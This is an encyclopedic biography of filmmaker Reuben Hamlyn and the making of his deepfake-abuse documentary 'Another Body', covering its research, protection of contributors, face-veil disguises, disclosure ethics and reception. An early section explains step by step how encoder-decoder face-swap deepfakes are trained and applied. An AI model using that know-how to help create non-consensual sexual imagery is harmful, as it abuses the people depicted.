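# Reuben Hamlyn, co-director of "Another Body"

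## Studies and first films, to 2019

Reuben Hamlyn is a writer, director and editor from London who works in New York. He is known mainly for "Another Body" (2023), which he directed with Sophie Compton. The documentary follows an American engineering student, given the pseudonym Taylor, who finds deepfake pornography of herself online. A deepfake is a video or image in which machine learning has replaced one person's face or voice with another's. The film won a special jury prize at the South by Southwest festival in Texas. TorinoFilmLab's *Reuben Hamlyn*, a biography from a film-development programme in Turin, also lists an Emmy nomination for directing and two nominations at the British Independent Film Awards. "Another Body" was his first feature. Before making it, he earned a degree, did some part-time camera work and made two short films, one about wrestlers and one about an app.

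### A paper on 4chan

Hamlyn studied Liberal Arts at King's College London and graduated in 2018. While studying, he worked part-time as a videographer and in production companies, and later said he had to learn to organise and prioritise. He had not much enjoyed studying at school, and King's was the first place where research excited him. He traces "Another Body" to one piece of that research. In *We want this film to influence policy to help protect the lives of women*, a 2024 King's alumni profile, he recalls taking a module in Vernacular Theory and analysing the website 4chan in his final paper. In cultural studies, "vernacular theory" usually means the theorising that people outside universities do about their own culture, which makes a forum with its own slang, jokes and politics an obvious subject.

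4chan is an anonymous image-posting forum. Christopher Poole, then a teenager in New York, set it up in 2003 on the model of Japanese image boards. It has several dozen boards, each with its own subject, from cooking to politics. A user starts a thread by posting an image, usually with some text, and other users reply underneath. Nobody needs an account, and almost everyone posts under the default name "Anonymous", so users build no reputation and have little to lose by what they post. Each board holds a limited number of threads. A new reply normally lifts a thread back to the top, while threads without replies sink until the site deletes them, so posts that provoke people quickly do well.

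Many of 4chan's boards cover ordinary hobbies, but King's College London describes the site as a notorious meeting place for the alt-right, a loose far-right movement that grew up online in the 2010s. The university says the site also carries a lot of material devoted to image-based sexual abuse, which means making, taking or sharing sexual images of a person without consent, whether the images are real or fabricated.

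Nothing in Hamlyn's account suggests that the paper dealt with deepfakes. He remembers reading about the technology on Reddit around the time he graduated. In GirlTalkHQ's *A Dive Into The Danger Of Deepfakes, In New Documentary 'Another Body'*, however, Compton recalls that Hamlyn was researching the alt-right on 4chan when he "discovered this problem" and brought it to her. The two accounts may describe different moments in the same period of reading, since Hamlyn also recalls that many 4chan users took up the technology to make sexual images of women without their consent.

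### How deepfakes began, and how a face swap works

The word "deepfake" comes from the username of a Reddit user who called himself "Deepfakes", a play on "deep learning" and "fake". Late in 2017 he began posting pornographic videos in which he had put the faces of famous women onto the bodies of porn performers. A reporter at Motherboard, Vice's technology section, traced him and published the first in-depth article on the practice that December. He described himself to her as "just a programmer who has an interest in machine learning". By mid-January 2018 other Reddit users had built FakeApp, a program that let people with no programming skill do the same. On 7 February Reddit changed its rules to ban involuntary pornography explicitly.

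People had been pasting celebrities' faces onto pornographic photographs for years. Deepfakes extended this to video and automated most of the work. The basic method uses two sets of face pictures, one of person A, who appears in the original video, and one of person B, whose face will replace A's.

1. Software finds the face in every picture, crops it and lines it up, so that eyes and mouths fall in roughly the same place.
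2. A neural network called the encoder compresses each face, whether A's or B's, into a much shorter list of numbers.
3. Two further networks, called decoders, turn such lists back into faces. One trains only on A and the other only on B.
4. Training adjusts all three networks, over many thousands of rounds, to shrink the difference between each original picture and its reconstruction.
5. To make the swap, the software encodes a frame of A and runs the result through B's decoder.

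The two people share one encoder, but each has a separate decoder. Because the encoder's list of numbers has to work for either decoder, it comes to represent the expression, head angle and lighting, which vary in both faces. The features that make B look like B end up in B's decoder. If E is the encoder and D_A and D_B are the decoders, the ordinary reconstruction of a frame x of person A is D_A(E(x)), and the swap is D_B(E(x)), which is B's face with A's expression and pose. The software repeats this for every frame, pastes the new face over the old one and blends the edges and skin tone. The body, hair and room stay as they were in the original video.

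B's decoder can draw B convincingly only at angles and with expressions similar to those in its training pictures, so a maker in 2018 wanted hundreds of images of the target. Actresses had thousands online, and so, increasingly, did anyone with a busy social media account. The only other requirements were a good graphics processor and patience. The Vice reporter watched hours of the results and found that most were silent clips a few seconds long, fairly believable at low resolution when the training had gone well. When it had gone badly, faces smeared and twisted, and users posted the failures so that others could learn from them. They discussed the women in these clips as datasets and training times.

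Each of these videos used one woman's face and a performer's body without the consent of either. One porn performer who saw an early example objected to the theft of performers' work. A minor YouTube celebrity, close to tears, described learning about a deepfake of herself from her audience, who were mostly of middle-school age and wanted to know whether it was really her. This practice is called deepfake abuse, meaning image-based sexual abuse carried out with deepfakes.

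News coverage soon moved on to another fear, that somebody would fake a president announcing a nuclear strike. Hamlyn recalls that the first media reports, with their warnings about democracy, appeared six months after he read about the technology in 2018. Motherboard's article had come out in December 2017, so he is probably thinking of the later and much wider alarm. By then, he told King's College London, the use of deepfakes against women was growing at a terrifying pace.

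He had left the subject alone until then because, he explained, "I initially didn't think this was my story to tell." He has not said why he felt that way. The most likely reason is that deepfake abuse overwhelmingly affected women and he was a man with no experience of it. His later actions fit that reading. He called Compton, a friend who had worked on a play about image-based sexual violence, and when Kermode (2023) interviewed him about the finished film, he stressed more than once that survivors had led it. But he was also a new graduate who had not made a feature, and he could have had other reasons.

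### "BROTHER!" and "Roger"

His own films in these years were short and cheap. "BROTHER!" is an experimental documentary about masculinity among fans and performers of professional wrestling. *Reuben Hamlyn*, a biography from Italy's Ennesimo Film Festival, says the film investigates the "swollen and synthetic forms of masculinity" in that subculture. It showed at the Copeland Gallery in London, and the magazines Tank, It's Nice That and i-D featured it, according to a 2021 biography in the International Documentary Association's *Another Body*. In 2018, Hamlyn also shot material in Himachal Pradesh, in northern India, for a short documentary that he was still developing when the festival wrote its biography.

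TryBooking's *Brother!*, a ticketing notice, later advertised a screening of "BROTHER!" and a discussion with Hamlyn at the Minories, a gallery in Colchester. The notice links to a project on men's mental health, and The Minories' *Fragile Strength* dates that project's exhibition to June and July 2025. The notice describes the film as a work about brotherhood, vulnerability and emotional resilience, which is much gentler than "swollen and synthetic". Both descriptions can fit a film about men performing toughness, and the exhibition probably influenced the later one.

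"Roger" came out of a 2018 competition in which the British Film Institute (BFI) and the BBC invited new film-makers to propose shorts about living in a digital world, to mark thirty years of the World Wide Web. The terms, printed in the Glasgow newspaper Evening Times, excluded anyone with a key creative credit on a feature or a broadcast programme, or on more than three professional shorts. Successful applicants would get between £3,000 and £5,000. Proposals were due by 16 October, so Hamlyn was working on "Roger" at roughly the same time as he was reading about deepfakes and deciding not to pursue the subject.

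The film is a 13-minute drama. Lena starts a job with a gig-work app that supplies clients with a domestic assistant, known as a "Roger", with whom they never communicate directly. She finds this unnerving and tries to form a relationship with the man she works for, through what the BFI synopsis calls "unexpected means", but the attempt goes badly. Ennesimo Film Festival's *Roger wins the Ennesimo Macchine mention* gives the jury's view that the assistant dares to break the rules of her employment and the client cannot tolerate it.

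The jury took "Roger" to be about people and machines. It called Lena a virtual assistant and compared her to Amazon's Alexa and the operating system in Spike Jonze's film "Her". The synopses describe a woman doing a job. Both descriptions fit if the service exists to let clients treat a human worker like software, in which case the drama begins when she refuses to behave that way. The cast list on the streaming service Plex credits Mia Soteriou as Lena and Hamlyn as writer and director.

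The organisers commissioned eleven films, which BFI's *Born Digital* describes as a mixture of drama, documentary and experimental work on subjects such as AI, privacy, isolation and love. "Roger" premiered at BFI Southbank in London. BBC Four then broadcast the films on 17 March 2019, with an introduction by a Radio 1 presenter. TheTVDB's *Introduction* (2019) includes the gig economy among the evening's themes. Hamlyn's biographies say "Roger" was commissioned to "open" the Born Digital season. This more likely refers to the BFI's own season, which the eleven shorts opened as a group. "Roger" did not open the television evening, since TheTVDB's *All Seasons* places it sixth, after the introduction and four other items.

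"Roger" received its main award in 2020, when Ennesimo gave it the "machines" mention in a themed selection for festivalfilosofia, an Italian philosophy festival. Hamlyn's biographies call this a Jury Prize, which slightly overstates it, though the festival's announcement also describes the film as the winner of that edition. The same biographies list a Young Talent Award from the New Renaissance Film Festival, a feature in Vogue Italia and a Guardian notice that named "Roger" a highlight of the programme.

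### What recurs in "Another Body"

In 2021, while "Another Body" was in production, Hamlyn's International Documentary Association biography described the films as using "the intimate frame of individual experience" to look at power, injustice and the effect of technology on identity and behaviour. This is a fair account of the feature, but it may slightly overstate how well the shorts fit these themes, because whoever wrote it already knew where the work was heading and the digital theme of "Roger" came from the commissioners' brief. Hamlyn has not named either short as a source for "Another Body".

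Still, the two films are clearly alike in some ways. "Roger" approaches the gig economy through one worker and one client, and "Another Body" approaches deepfake abuse through one student. On its page for the film, the sales company Cinephil presents her story as a way of "humanizing a vast social issue". In both films, software comes between a woman and the people who deal with her, and they respond to something other than the person she is. But the harm is different. Lena wants someone to know her and has a job that requires her to stay out of sight, whereas Taylor has to deal with strangers who think they have already seen her. Hamlyn told Kermode that some of the men who contacted Taylor assumed she was publishing pornography and soliciting.

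The other recurring subject is what men are like among themselves. It appears in "BROTHER!" and the 4chan paper, neither of which followed a commissioner's brief, and again in the feature, this time on an engineering course rather than a forum. By Hamlyn's account, Taylor and a friend who appears in the film were the only two women among the course's fifty students. They had felt they had to accept the sexism around them, and part of the story he and Compton went on to film is how the two women found out what some of the men they considered friends really thought of them.

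## Making "Another Body" with Sophie Compton

Hamlyn took up the subject when he called Sophie Compton, a friend of some years who had worked on a play about image-based sexual violence. He told King's College London that they decided soon afterwards to make a documentary. Neither had directed a feature. Compton had produced and directed six plays as artistic director of the theatre company Power Play, including "Funeral Flowers", which won a Fringe First award at Edinburgh. According to her 2021 biography from the International Documentary Association, her campaigning had led to Law Commission proposals for new legislation. She had also trained in trauma-informed practice, a way of working that lets people who have been through violence control what they disclose and when. She was already directing "Holloway", a documentary about women returning to the closed London prison where they had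 served time. It premiered in 2024.

Compton said in an interview with Martin (2023), in *SXSW 2023*, that she had mostly told stories about injustice to women, that Hamlyn was "just amazing at his craft", and that neither could have made the film alone. Hamlyn could shoot and edit, and he knew 4chan from his degree. Compton knew how to work with survivors and how to campaign. Her joining may also have eased his doubt about whether the story was his to tell.

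Compton also found the film's producer, Elizabeth Woodward, whom she approached after a London screening. Woodward had produced "The Great Hack" (2019), a documentary about Facebook data and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, but had only vaguely heard of deepfakes. Compton told her that the real problem was pornography and violence against women rather than politics. Woodward then met Hamlyn, who had just moved to New York, and signed on. Compton later told GirlTalkHQ that Woodward built a team around the directors so they could concentrate on the investigation, the creative work and supporting their contributors.

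Accounts of when this began differ by a year. Kent (2024), in *We Need A Digital #MeToo*, writes that Compton came across the deepfake forums on 4chan in 2020. But when Mullen interviewed the directors in the autumn of 2023 for *Another Body Shows the Darker Side of Deepfakes and AI*, Hamlyn mentioned their phone calls "over the last four years", which points to 2019. He told King's that he called Compton roughly six months after graduating in 2018, which also points to 2019, and the release date of "The Great Hack" fits that year too. The partnership most likely dates from 2019. Compton may have started reading the forums closely in 2020, or Kent may have counted back four years from the article.

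### Finding Taylor

In Smith's interview for Dazed, *Another Body* (2023), Compton said the research on 4chan took about three months. Hamlyn called it "really horrible mind-warping research". They wanted to learn how the people who made and requested deepfakes operated, and to find a possible participant for the film. Hamlyn noticed that posters discussed the videos as if they were harmless, while also using them to humiliate the women they depicted. Compton was struck by how much of the talk was joking and bonding between men. She told Rodgers, in *The rise of AI 'porn'*, that makers even debated a kind of professional ethics, arguing over whether one of them had copied another's style, with no thought for the woman whose face they had used.

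A specialist suggested a way to find the women. The directors took a single frame from a video and ran a reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture online. They reasoned that a deepfake on one site would probably be on others. One frame from 4chan led them to Pornhub and XVideos, and to a profile in Taylor's name. They recognised the videos as deepfakes and assumed that somebody was impersonating her. (Hamlyn told King's that they found her "on another site", which fits if 4chan supplied the picture and the pornography sites supplied the name.)

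The profile gave her full name, hometown and school. Publishing such details is called doxxing, and it had already let strangers harass her. The details also made it easy for Hamlyn and Compton to contact her. They consulted survivors, and the lawyer who appears in the film, about whether and how to write to her. Compton worried, "What if we were the first people to tell her about this situation?"

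Hamlyn recalls that most of the message told Taylor what they had found and listed sources of psychological and legal help. It then said that they were making a film and that she could get in touch if she wanted to share her story. Compton included links to her own social media and to the campaign they had begun to build. Hamlyn told King's that the message also covered their plan for keeping Taylor anonymous, but in his other interviews he says they discussed this later. In every version, the message disclosed the film.

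When the message arrived, the videos had been online for about a month, and Taylor had known about them for a week or two. Many unknown men were writing to her at the time, and she had noticed Compton viewing her LinkedIn profile and wondered why a British film-maker was looking at it. Hamlyn says Taylor answered the next day. Compton told Mullen that Taylor signed up "essentially after one call", while Hamlyn told Martin that it took "a few conversations". Both could be true if she agreed in principle on the first call and settled the terms later. Either way, it was a quick decision for someone who had learned of the abuse only weeks earlier. Hamlyn says Taylor agreed because she was promised anonymity and a say in how the film was made, and because she hoped something useful might come out of it.

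### Why Taylor filmed herself

Taylor recorded much of her story as video diaries. Hamlyn told Kermode in an Eye For Film interview that he and Compton had always intended to use self-recording. But the first reason he gave was Taylor's problems with her mental health, which they learned about only after contacting her. They may have liked the form from the start and found a better reason for it once they knew her. They did not want to bring a film crew to her when she was vulnerable. With her own camera, she could choose when to speak and when to stop recording, though she did not necessarily control the edit, where the directors worked with two editors, Isabel Freeman and Rabab Haj Yahya.

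Hamlyn's other reason was that a diary spoken to camera looks like the pictures and videos women post of themselves, which people scrape to make deepfakes. He did not want the film to suggest that women should protect themselves by leaving the internet, so it closes with a sequence celebrating women who put themselves online.

The directors were already planning to make the film mostly at a distance when the pandemic made it, as Hamlyn put it, "a slightly more attractive prospect". Not all of the footage came from Taylor's camera. The credits in the British Council's *Another Body* include a director of photography, Nausheen Dadabhoy, and King's published a behind-the-scenes photograph of a crew interviewing a woman under bright light.

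### From a short to a feature

At first the directors thought they were making a 30-minute short. They had Taylor's account of what had happened to her but did not know who was responsible. The finished film runs 80 minutes, mainly because of what Taylor and a second woman, Julia, later discovered.

Hamlyn and Compton knew about Julia before Taylor did. They had seen deepfakes of her, contacted her and noticed that she went to the same university as Taylor. Hamlyn told Mullen that they assumed the two cases were connected but did not know whether the women were friends. They interviewed the women separately and did not introduce them. The women found out through a Discord group chat, when Julia's boyfriend posted about deepfakes. Taylor first feared that he meant hers and that her friends now knew. Then she realised that somebody had targeted Julia too, and the two began to investigate together.

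It is hard to fault the directors for not telling Taylor about Julia, since that would have meant revealing Julia's abuse without her permission. But the two women might have supported each other sooner had they known, and the directors' silence also gave the film one of its turns. It would have been more cautious to ask each woman whether she wanted to hear from anyone else in her position. Hamlyn did not tell Mullen whether they tried that.

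The two women came to believe that the maker was Mike, a former friend from their course. Compton said they could "triangulate" only because he had done this on such a large scale and left so many traces. Presumably each additional target narrowed the list of people who could be connected to all of them. One target was Gibi, a YouTuber who makes ASMR videos, which use quiet sounds to relax the viewer. According to Smith, the women concluded that he was taking revenge after both had refused to keep acting as his stand-in therapists.

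This remains an allegation. Compton said in 2023 that the film's information had gone through a legal review, that she would stand behind it in court, and that Gibi was pursuing a legal case based on the same evidence. Hamlyn thought a defamation claim would have no grounds because the film does not use the man's real name. A pseudonym is weaker protection than the legal review, since people who know the man could still recognise him.

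Taylor did not get the resolution she wanted. One of Woodward's favourite parts of the film comes after the investigation, when Taylor tells the lawyer she feels she has not accomplished much and he replies that what she has done is extraordinary. Compton told Mullen that most victims never identify the person responsible.

### The police response

Police told Taylor they could do little because her state had not outlawed deepfakes, according to The Irish Times's review, *Another Body* (2024). Compton told Smith that Taylor was also asked what she had done to make someone do this to her. Officers eventually called Mike. Rodgers reports that he neither confirmed nor denied making the videos, and that the police took no further action.

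The directors cut a scene in which Taylor gets a detective. Her father had a friend whose cousin worked for the state police, and the family used that connection to put on pressure. Hamlyn said that without that pressure nobody would have assigned her a detective, and that even then the detective dealt with her very poorly. He said they cut the scene to streamline the edit. The cut removed evidence that the case got more police attention than most, and that this attention achieved little.

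Hamlyn and Compton approached the police, mainly for archive material. They asked for recordings of all Taylor's calls and received only the first. They also obtained the police report, which Hamlyn said matched her account and seemed "quite apathetic and lazy". They left the report out too, because they wanted survivors rather than officials to carry the film. Taylor did not want to face the police again with the evidence she had found. Viewers therefore hear her side and the one recorded call, without an explanation from the police or the report, which would have been useful corroboration.

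American law treated sexual images of children much more strictly than deepfakes of adults, even if the body in the video belonged to an adult. Hamlyn said people had therefore also told survivors to go through their own deepfakes and check whether the maker had used any photo taken before they turned 18. Hamlyn considered this impossible and likely to hurt them again.

### Risks to the contributors

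Writing to Taylor could have hurt her. If she had not known about the videos, the directors would have been breaking the news. She did know, so they were two more strangers in her inbox. They were also offering help while wanting something from her. Leaving the film out of the first message would have put less pressure on her but misled her about why they had gone looking. Mentioning it last and leaving her to reply was a reasonable compromise. It worked with Taylor, but many of the other women they wrote to never answered, which Compton found completely understandable. Their silence is not evidence of how the message affected them.

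Filming the investigation carried a different risk, because Taylor might learn on camera that a friend had done this to her. Compton distinguished between triggering someone, which can sometimes be part of healing, and traumatising her again. The team planned support for before and after the session and stayed on the call throughout. Taylor also had therapy separate from the production, so she would not feel her care depended on what she delivered for the film. Compton justified the session by saying that Taylor wanted the truth for herself, and suggested it would have been harder to defend if it had been only for the film.

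The directors had offered anonymity from the beginning, using an actor's face to hide Taylor's. They also had to decide how much of the pornography to show. During their research, Noelle Martin, an Australian campaigner whom Hamlyn described as the first person to speak publicly about being a target of deepfakes, urged them not to shy away from the horror of what these communities did. Hamlyn worried about being gratuitous, but thought people who did not understand this kind of abuse needed to see some of it. He said their approach shifted as they worked. The directors also took advice from cybersecurity experts because they expected 4chan users to come after them.

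Taylor's close relationship with the directors was both a safeguard and a risk. Hamlyn said that he, Compton and Taylor were in regular contact during the pandemic, when people saw few others, and became "very close very quickly". Taylor grew more open about her mental health as she came to trust them. She believed in speaking about it on principle, though Hamlyn said she was also afraid. The same trust can make it harder for a contributor to refuse a request or pull out. Both directors knew Taylor well, but they also had an interest in defending their film. They called the process cathartic for her, and Hamlyn described her growing from someone barely out of childhood into an independent woman planning her next ten years.

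Hamlyn was frank with Mullen about the limits of these safeguards. He said that documentary-makers take on a great deal of responsibility without training or a good guide to best practice, and that deadlines sometimes left no time for a two-hour group therapy session. He added, "Sometimes it's hard to get everything right ethically as well." At times the team thought something was not right and had to "roll back and reorient". He gave no example, so it is impossible to judge how serious the mistakes were.

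### Funders and labs

Compton thought the way documentaries are funded made this care harder. She told Mullen that the worst part was having to stop work for two months or a year and leave contributors "in a certain state".

Most of the support on record came in 2021. The Sundance Institute's archive lists the project in that year's Catalyst Forum, and its description of the film already mentions Taylor's video diaries, synthetic media and animation. Sundance Institute's *Catalyst* describes the programme as the institute's film-financing arm, which connects independent investors with film-makers. In May, the project took part in Deal Maker, a pitching programme run by Hot Docs, the Toronto documentary festival. Playback's *Projects from Tasha Hubbard, Oya Media Group among Hot Docs Deal Maker* (2021) reports that 36 projects from 19 countries and territories pitched to more than 90 decision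 makers in one-to-one online meetings. The British Council lists the Hot Docs Forum instead, but Deal Maker is probably right, since both Hamlyn's profile at the International Documentary Association and Woodward's website name it.

The association itself gave the film a production grant that October. It chose ten projects from more than 300 applications to share $600,000, according to International Documentary Association's *IDA Enterprise Documentary Fund Announces 2021 Slate of Journalistic Film Grants* (2021). The average was $60,000 each, though the announcement does not give individual amounts. The grant also came with help from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a documentary law clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a group of freelance investigative reporters. That help may have mattered as much as the money to two first-time feature directors preparing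 to accuse a man of making the videos. The documentary financier Impact Partners also backed the film, and the British Council's credits list fourteen executive producers.

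## Deepfake disguises and the film's release, 2023–2024

Hamlyn and Compton offered to disguise Taylor with a deepfake. The film-makers call this disguise a face veil, an actor's face placed over a real contributor's face to hide her identity. Hamlyn told Mullen that few survivors had spoken publicly at the time, because those who did received a lot of abuse, and that he did not want to expose anyone to a 4chan mob. The idea excited Taylor because she was an engineer who loved new technology, and it was a chance to reclaim a tool that somebody had used against her.

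### One smile, from Taylor's camera to the screen

The team took some time to find a deepfake artist and chose Fernando Sánchez Liste. Woodward told Martin that the first work he finished for her was on another film, Dina Amer's drama "You Resemble Me", where changing faces represent a character's identity crisis. For "Another Body", the agency Casting Double found actors who were also activists of some kind and were willing to lend their faces. The credits in Dennis Schwartz's review list Ava Breuer as Taylor's face veil, and Faith Quinn and Julia Weinberg as face-veil actresses without specifying whom they cover.

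When Taylor smiles in a video diary, an AI system replaces her face with the actor's but keeps her expression. "That's the original Taylor smiling," Hamlyn told Smith, "it's just translated onto another's face." Compton told GirlTalkHQ that the system had no other purpose and that everyone whose data went into it had consented. Neither director told these interviewers what software Sánchez Liste used or how many pictures of the actor it needed.

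The pornographic videos had put Taylor's face on a performer's body, whereas the film puts somebody else's face on Taylor. Woodward described the face veil as an acting role, but if Hamlyn is right, most of the facial performance is Taylor's own.

Hamlyn said this gives the images "an emotional truth". Some evidence supports that, at least for smiles. *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* describes an experiment in which Wöhler and colleagues made face-swapped versions of three-second interview clips showing ten emotions. Viewers perceived happiness, fear, sadness and anger much as they did in the originals. They were worse at recognising disgust, found surprise less intense, and thought people who were disagreeing or thinking looked less sincere.

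Distress may survive a face swap less well. In *Detecting deepfakes through emotion*, researchers used software to measure expressions in face swaps of real people, and found less emotion, particularly negative emotion, than in the originals. If that happened here, the disguise softened the parts of Taylor's diaries that mattered most. But neither experiment used footage from "Another Body", and a carefully made swap may keep more of the original expression than the ones in the studies.

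The directors disguised text as well as faces. Compton told Martin that most of the messages on screen are rewritten versions of real ones, and that the team changed only identifying details. For example, the person who told Taylor about the videos was a college friend both in real life and in the film. Rewriting the messages is a sensible precaution, since a stranger could use an exact quotation to find its author. But viewers often read a reconstruction thinking it is the original, and they have to trust the directors and the film's legal review that nothing important changed.

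The audience learns about the veils only partway through the film. According to Cagey Films' *Sophie Compton & Reuben Hamlyn's Another Body (2023)*, the directors reveal that the women's names are false and their faces belong to actors as Taylor and Julia begin their own investigation. Until then, most viewers will have assumed they were looking at Taylor. Hamlyn told Mullen that he wanted to show the power of the technology to people who had seen only ridiculous deepfakes, such as Nicolas Cage's face on Arnold Schwarzenegger's body.

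### Consent and disclosure

Hamlyn does not think the technology is inherently bad. He told Smith that it could be revolutionary for documentary and video journalism, because sources could tell stories they could not safely tell before. But he said that both the contributor and the actor must consent, and that the film-makers must tell the audience they have used it.

He and Compton discussed these conditions on a panel in October 2023, as the film opened in the United States. The International Documentary Association's *Ethics, Anonymity & Deep Fakes* (2023) lists the other speakers as the film-maker Violeta Ayala and Raquel Vazquez Llorente, a human rights lawyer at Witness, an organisation that helps people use video to document abuses. Joshua Glick moderated.

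According to NAB Amplify, a broadcasting industry website, Hamlyn said that synthetic media were "dissolving trust in imagery", which he called the foundation of documentary. He therefore thought film-makers should teach audiences to recognise such techniques, but admitted that disclosure can be complicated and can interrupt a film's emotional course.

Vazquez Llorente wanted more than Hamlyn's conditions. She said film-makers should label anything AI-generated and consider watermarks or metadata, so that people could trace where the footage came from. She worried about "context collapse", which happens when a clip from a film circulates without its original explanation. She also asked whether anyone could reverse a mask and recover the face underneath. Ayala urged the audience to start drafting guidelines themselves instead of waiting for governments, which she did not trust to know where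 to stop.

### Kennedy's objection

Lisa Kennedy, who reviewed the film for The New York Times, found it most persuasive when experts discussed deepfakes and image-based sexual abuse. In a passage reproduced on Surf Wiki, a copy of Wikipedia, Kennedy wrote that using the same technology to protect Taylor and Julia raised ethical questions that the film "doesn't quite resolve". Kennedy also credited the directors with compassion and transparency.

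The directors say that consent makes the difference, and for Taylor and the actors that is a good answer. Taylor wanted the disguise. The actors knew what the film was about, and they probably had their own reasons to take part, since the team had looked for activists. But they accepted some risk, because their faces now appear in a story about pornography. A careless viewer could mistake an actor for the victim, and an angry 4chan user could target her.

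However, the film also uses images of people who presumably did not consent to appear in it. Kermode noticed a shot of a page advertising deepfake pornography of celebrities and politicians. Hamlyn's argument for showing some of this material is reasonable, but it rests on public interest rather than consent.

Disclosure is the weaker part of their case. Cagey Films asked whether a face veil is much different from filming somebody in shadow. One difference is that viewers can see immediately that a person in silhouette is hiding, but they can't see this with a good deepfake. The directors let the audience believe something false for the first part of "Another Body", then corrected it themselves, and viewers probably learn more from the surprise than they would from a caption. Their approach is still very different from that of "Roadrunner", Morgan Neville's 2021 documentary about the chef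 Anthony Bourdain. The Film Stage contrasted the two films because Neville had not disclosed his use of AI.

But only people who watch as far as the middle of the film see the reveal. A clip from the opening scenes, posted online without a label, would show an actor's face as Taylor's without disclosing the swap, which is the problem Vazquez Llorente described. A small permanent mark on the veiled footage would largely solve it but spoil the surprise. Kennedy was right that the film leaves this unresolved, and Hamlyn's remarks on the panel suggest he knew how hard it was to reconcile disclosure with drama.

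### How viewers respond to a disguised witness

David France had already used face veils in "Welcome to Chechnya" (2020), a documentary about activists helping LGBTQ+ people escape persecution in Chechnya. Twenty-three people, mostly from queer activist communities in New York, lent their faces for the disguises. Pan (2025), in *Industry Talk*, reports that the production asked participants for consent in several stages and told viewers in a brief note that it had digitally disguised people. The production also left the edges of the new faces slightly soft. France said viewers could tell from this halo that the faces had been manipulated, which gave them "a sense of relief" that the film was not exposing anyone to more danger.

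His team had worried that the softness would disturb people. The Dartmouth's *Professor Thalia Wheatley plays integral special effects role in new HBO documentary* (2020) describes how a Dartmouth College researcher tested the effect on viewers. They found the veiled person slightly less unsettling than the unveiled one, apparently because they feared for someone whose real face was showing. The result surprised the effects team, one of them told befores & afters (2021). Sánchez Liste's veils had to pass as real faces until the reveal, so at first viewers of "Another Body" could not be reassured by knowing that the faces were disguised.

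Viewers can doubt that a convincing face swap protects anyone, even when they know about it. In *Investigating the Perception of Facial Anonymization Techniques in 360° Videos* (2024), six participants had this doubt because the swaps were so hard to spot. Twelve recommended blurring, often because it looked natural or distracted them less. However, nobody in the study's 360-degree scenes was telling viewers a personal story, and blurring Taylor would have hidden her smile.

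The newest research suggests that disclosure has drawbacks of its own. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment in which researchers showed people real photographs and described some of them as AI-generated. It concludes that a belief about where a face came from can affect perception itself at an early stage. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026) report two online experiments in which 2,000 people watched video that AI had retouched, given a new background or replaced with an avatar. AI mediation lowered viewers' trust in the speaker and their confidence in their own judgments.

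Both findings are reasons for caution about Hamlyn's "emotional truth", because viewers may trust Taylor less once they know about the veil, even though her expressions have not changed. But a video call with an avatar is very different from an hour with a woman who has an obvious reason to hide, and viewers who understand that reason might trust her more. *Deep-privacy in documentaries* (2025), a conference presentation in Rome, addressed this question of empathy and credibility, but its published abstract gives no results.

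Partnership on AI's *How the BBC used face swapping to anonymize interviewees* describes a more optimistic example, a documentary in which the BBC swapped faces instead of blurring them and told viewers directly. The BBC concluded that this avoided the bias that blurred or pixelated faces usually create. Because the BBC was assessing its own programme, the example is better evidence that early disclosure is practical than that audiences respond well to it.

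### Premiere and release

"Another Body" premiered in March 2023 at South by Southwest (SXSW), where it competed for the documentary prize, which went to "Angel Applicant". The jury gave Hamlyn and Compton a Special Jury Award for Innovation in Storytelling. In a statement published by SXSW (2023), the jury wrote mostly about the disguises, saying the directors had used deepfakes "cleverly and thoughtfully" to show both what the technology could do and why it was dangerous. Impact Partners lists audience awards at the Champs-Élysées and Aegean film festivals and a place on the shortlist for the Grierson British Documentary Awards.

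Finding distributors was harder. Compton told GirlTalkHQ that the documentary market had collapsed and many streaming services were no longer supporting independent films. The team had to build distribution "piece by piece", an effort she called unsustainable. Utopia and Woodward's company, Willa, released the film in the United States. Film Threat described it as available in cinemas and on demand on 20 October 2023, but Compton remembered a release over Halloween weekend, so it may have opened in stages. It reached Toronto on 10 November and British cinemas on 24 November. The BBC showed it in its documentary strand Storyville in February 2024.

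### Reviews

Rotten Tomatoes counts 91 per cent of 33 reviews of the film as favourable, though that figure doesn't measure how much the critics liked it. Owen Gleiberman of Variety called it "groundbreaking, creepy, fascinating, and important". Benji Wilson gave it four stars out of five in the Daily Telegraph, and Wendy Ide gave it three in the Observer.

Several reviewers judged the film separately from its subject. Film Review Daily welcomed "Another Body" for raising the issue but did not think it was good film-making, and doubted that the subject suited a documentary feature. Kim Hughes of Original Cin gave it a C+ and wanted it to probe further. These complaints may partly stem from the directors' decision to focus closely on Taylor and leave officials out, which made the film intimate but limited how much it could explain.

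Robyn Bahr of the Hollywood Reporter, quoted in Criterion's *SXSW Awards and Headliners*, made a sharper criticism. She thought the film worked as a detective story but "falters as a sociological study", because it implied that the women had to be pure and desexualised to deserve sympathy. The directors did not hold that view. Hamlyn told Kermode that they were not attacking consensual pornography, and Compton told GirlTalkHQ that people who do porn for a living are no more to blame for deepfake abuse than anyone else. But Bahr was judging the film itself, and a fuller role for one of the performers whose bodies appear in deepfakes would have answered her criticism better than an interview could.

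### British and American nominations

The film received two nominations at the 2023 British Independent Film Awards but won neither award. BFI's *BIFAs 2023* (2023) lists Hamlyn and Compton for Best Debut Director – Feature Documentary, and both of them with Isabel Freeman and Woodward for Best Feature Documentary. According to BFI's *British Independent Film Awards 2023* (2023), Chloe Abrahams won the directing award for "The Taste of Mango", and "If the Streets Were on Fire" won Best Feature Documentary.

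"Another Body" was nominated in July 2024 for Outstanding Direction: Documentary at the 45th News & Documentary Emmy Awards, which are separate from the Primetime Emmys. NATAS's *Nominees Announced for the 45th Annual News & Documentary Emmy® Awards* (2024) lists four other nominees, two from Netflix and one each from AMC+ and National Geographic. It gives a channel or streaming service for each of those four, but gives the address of the film's website for "Another Body".

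## The campaign against deepfake abuse, and Hamlyn's work to 2026

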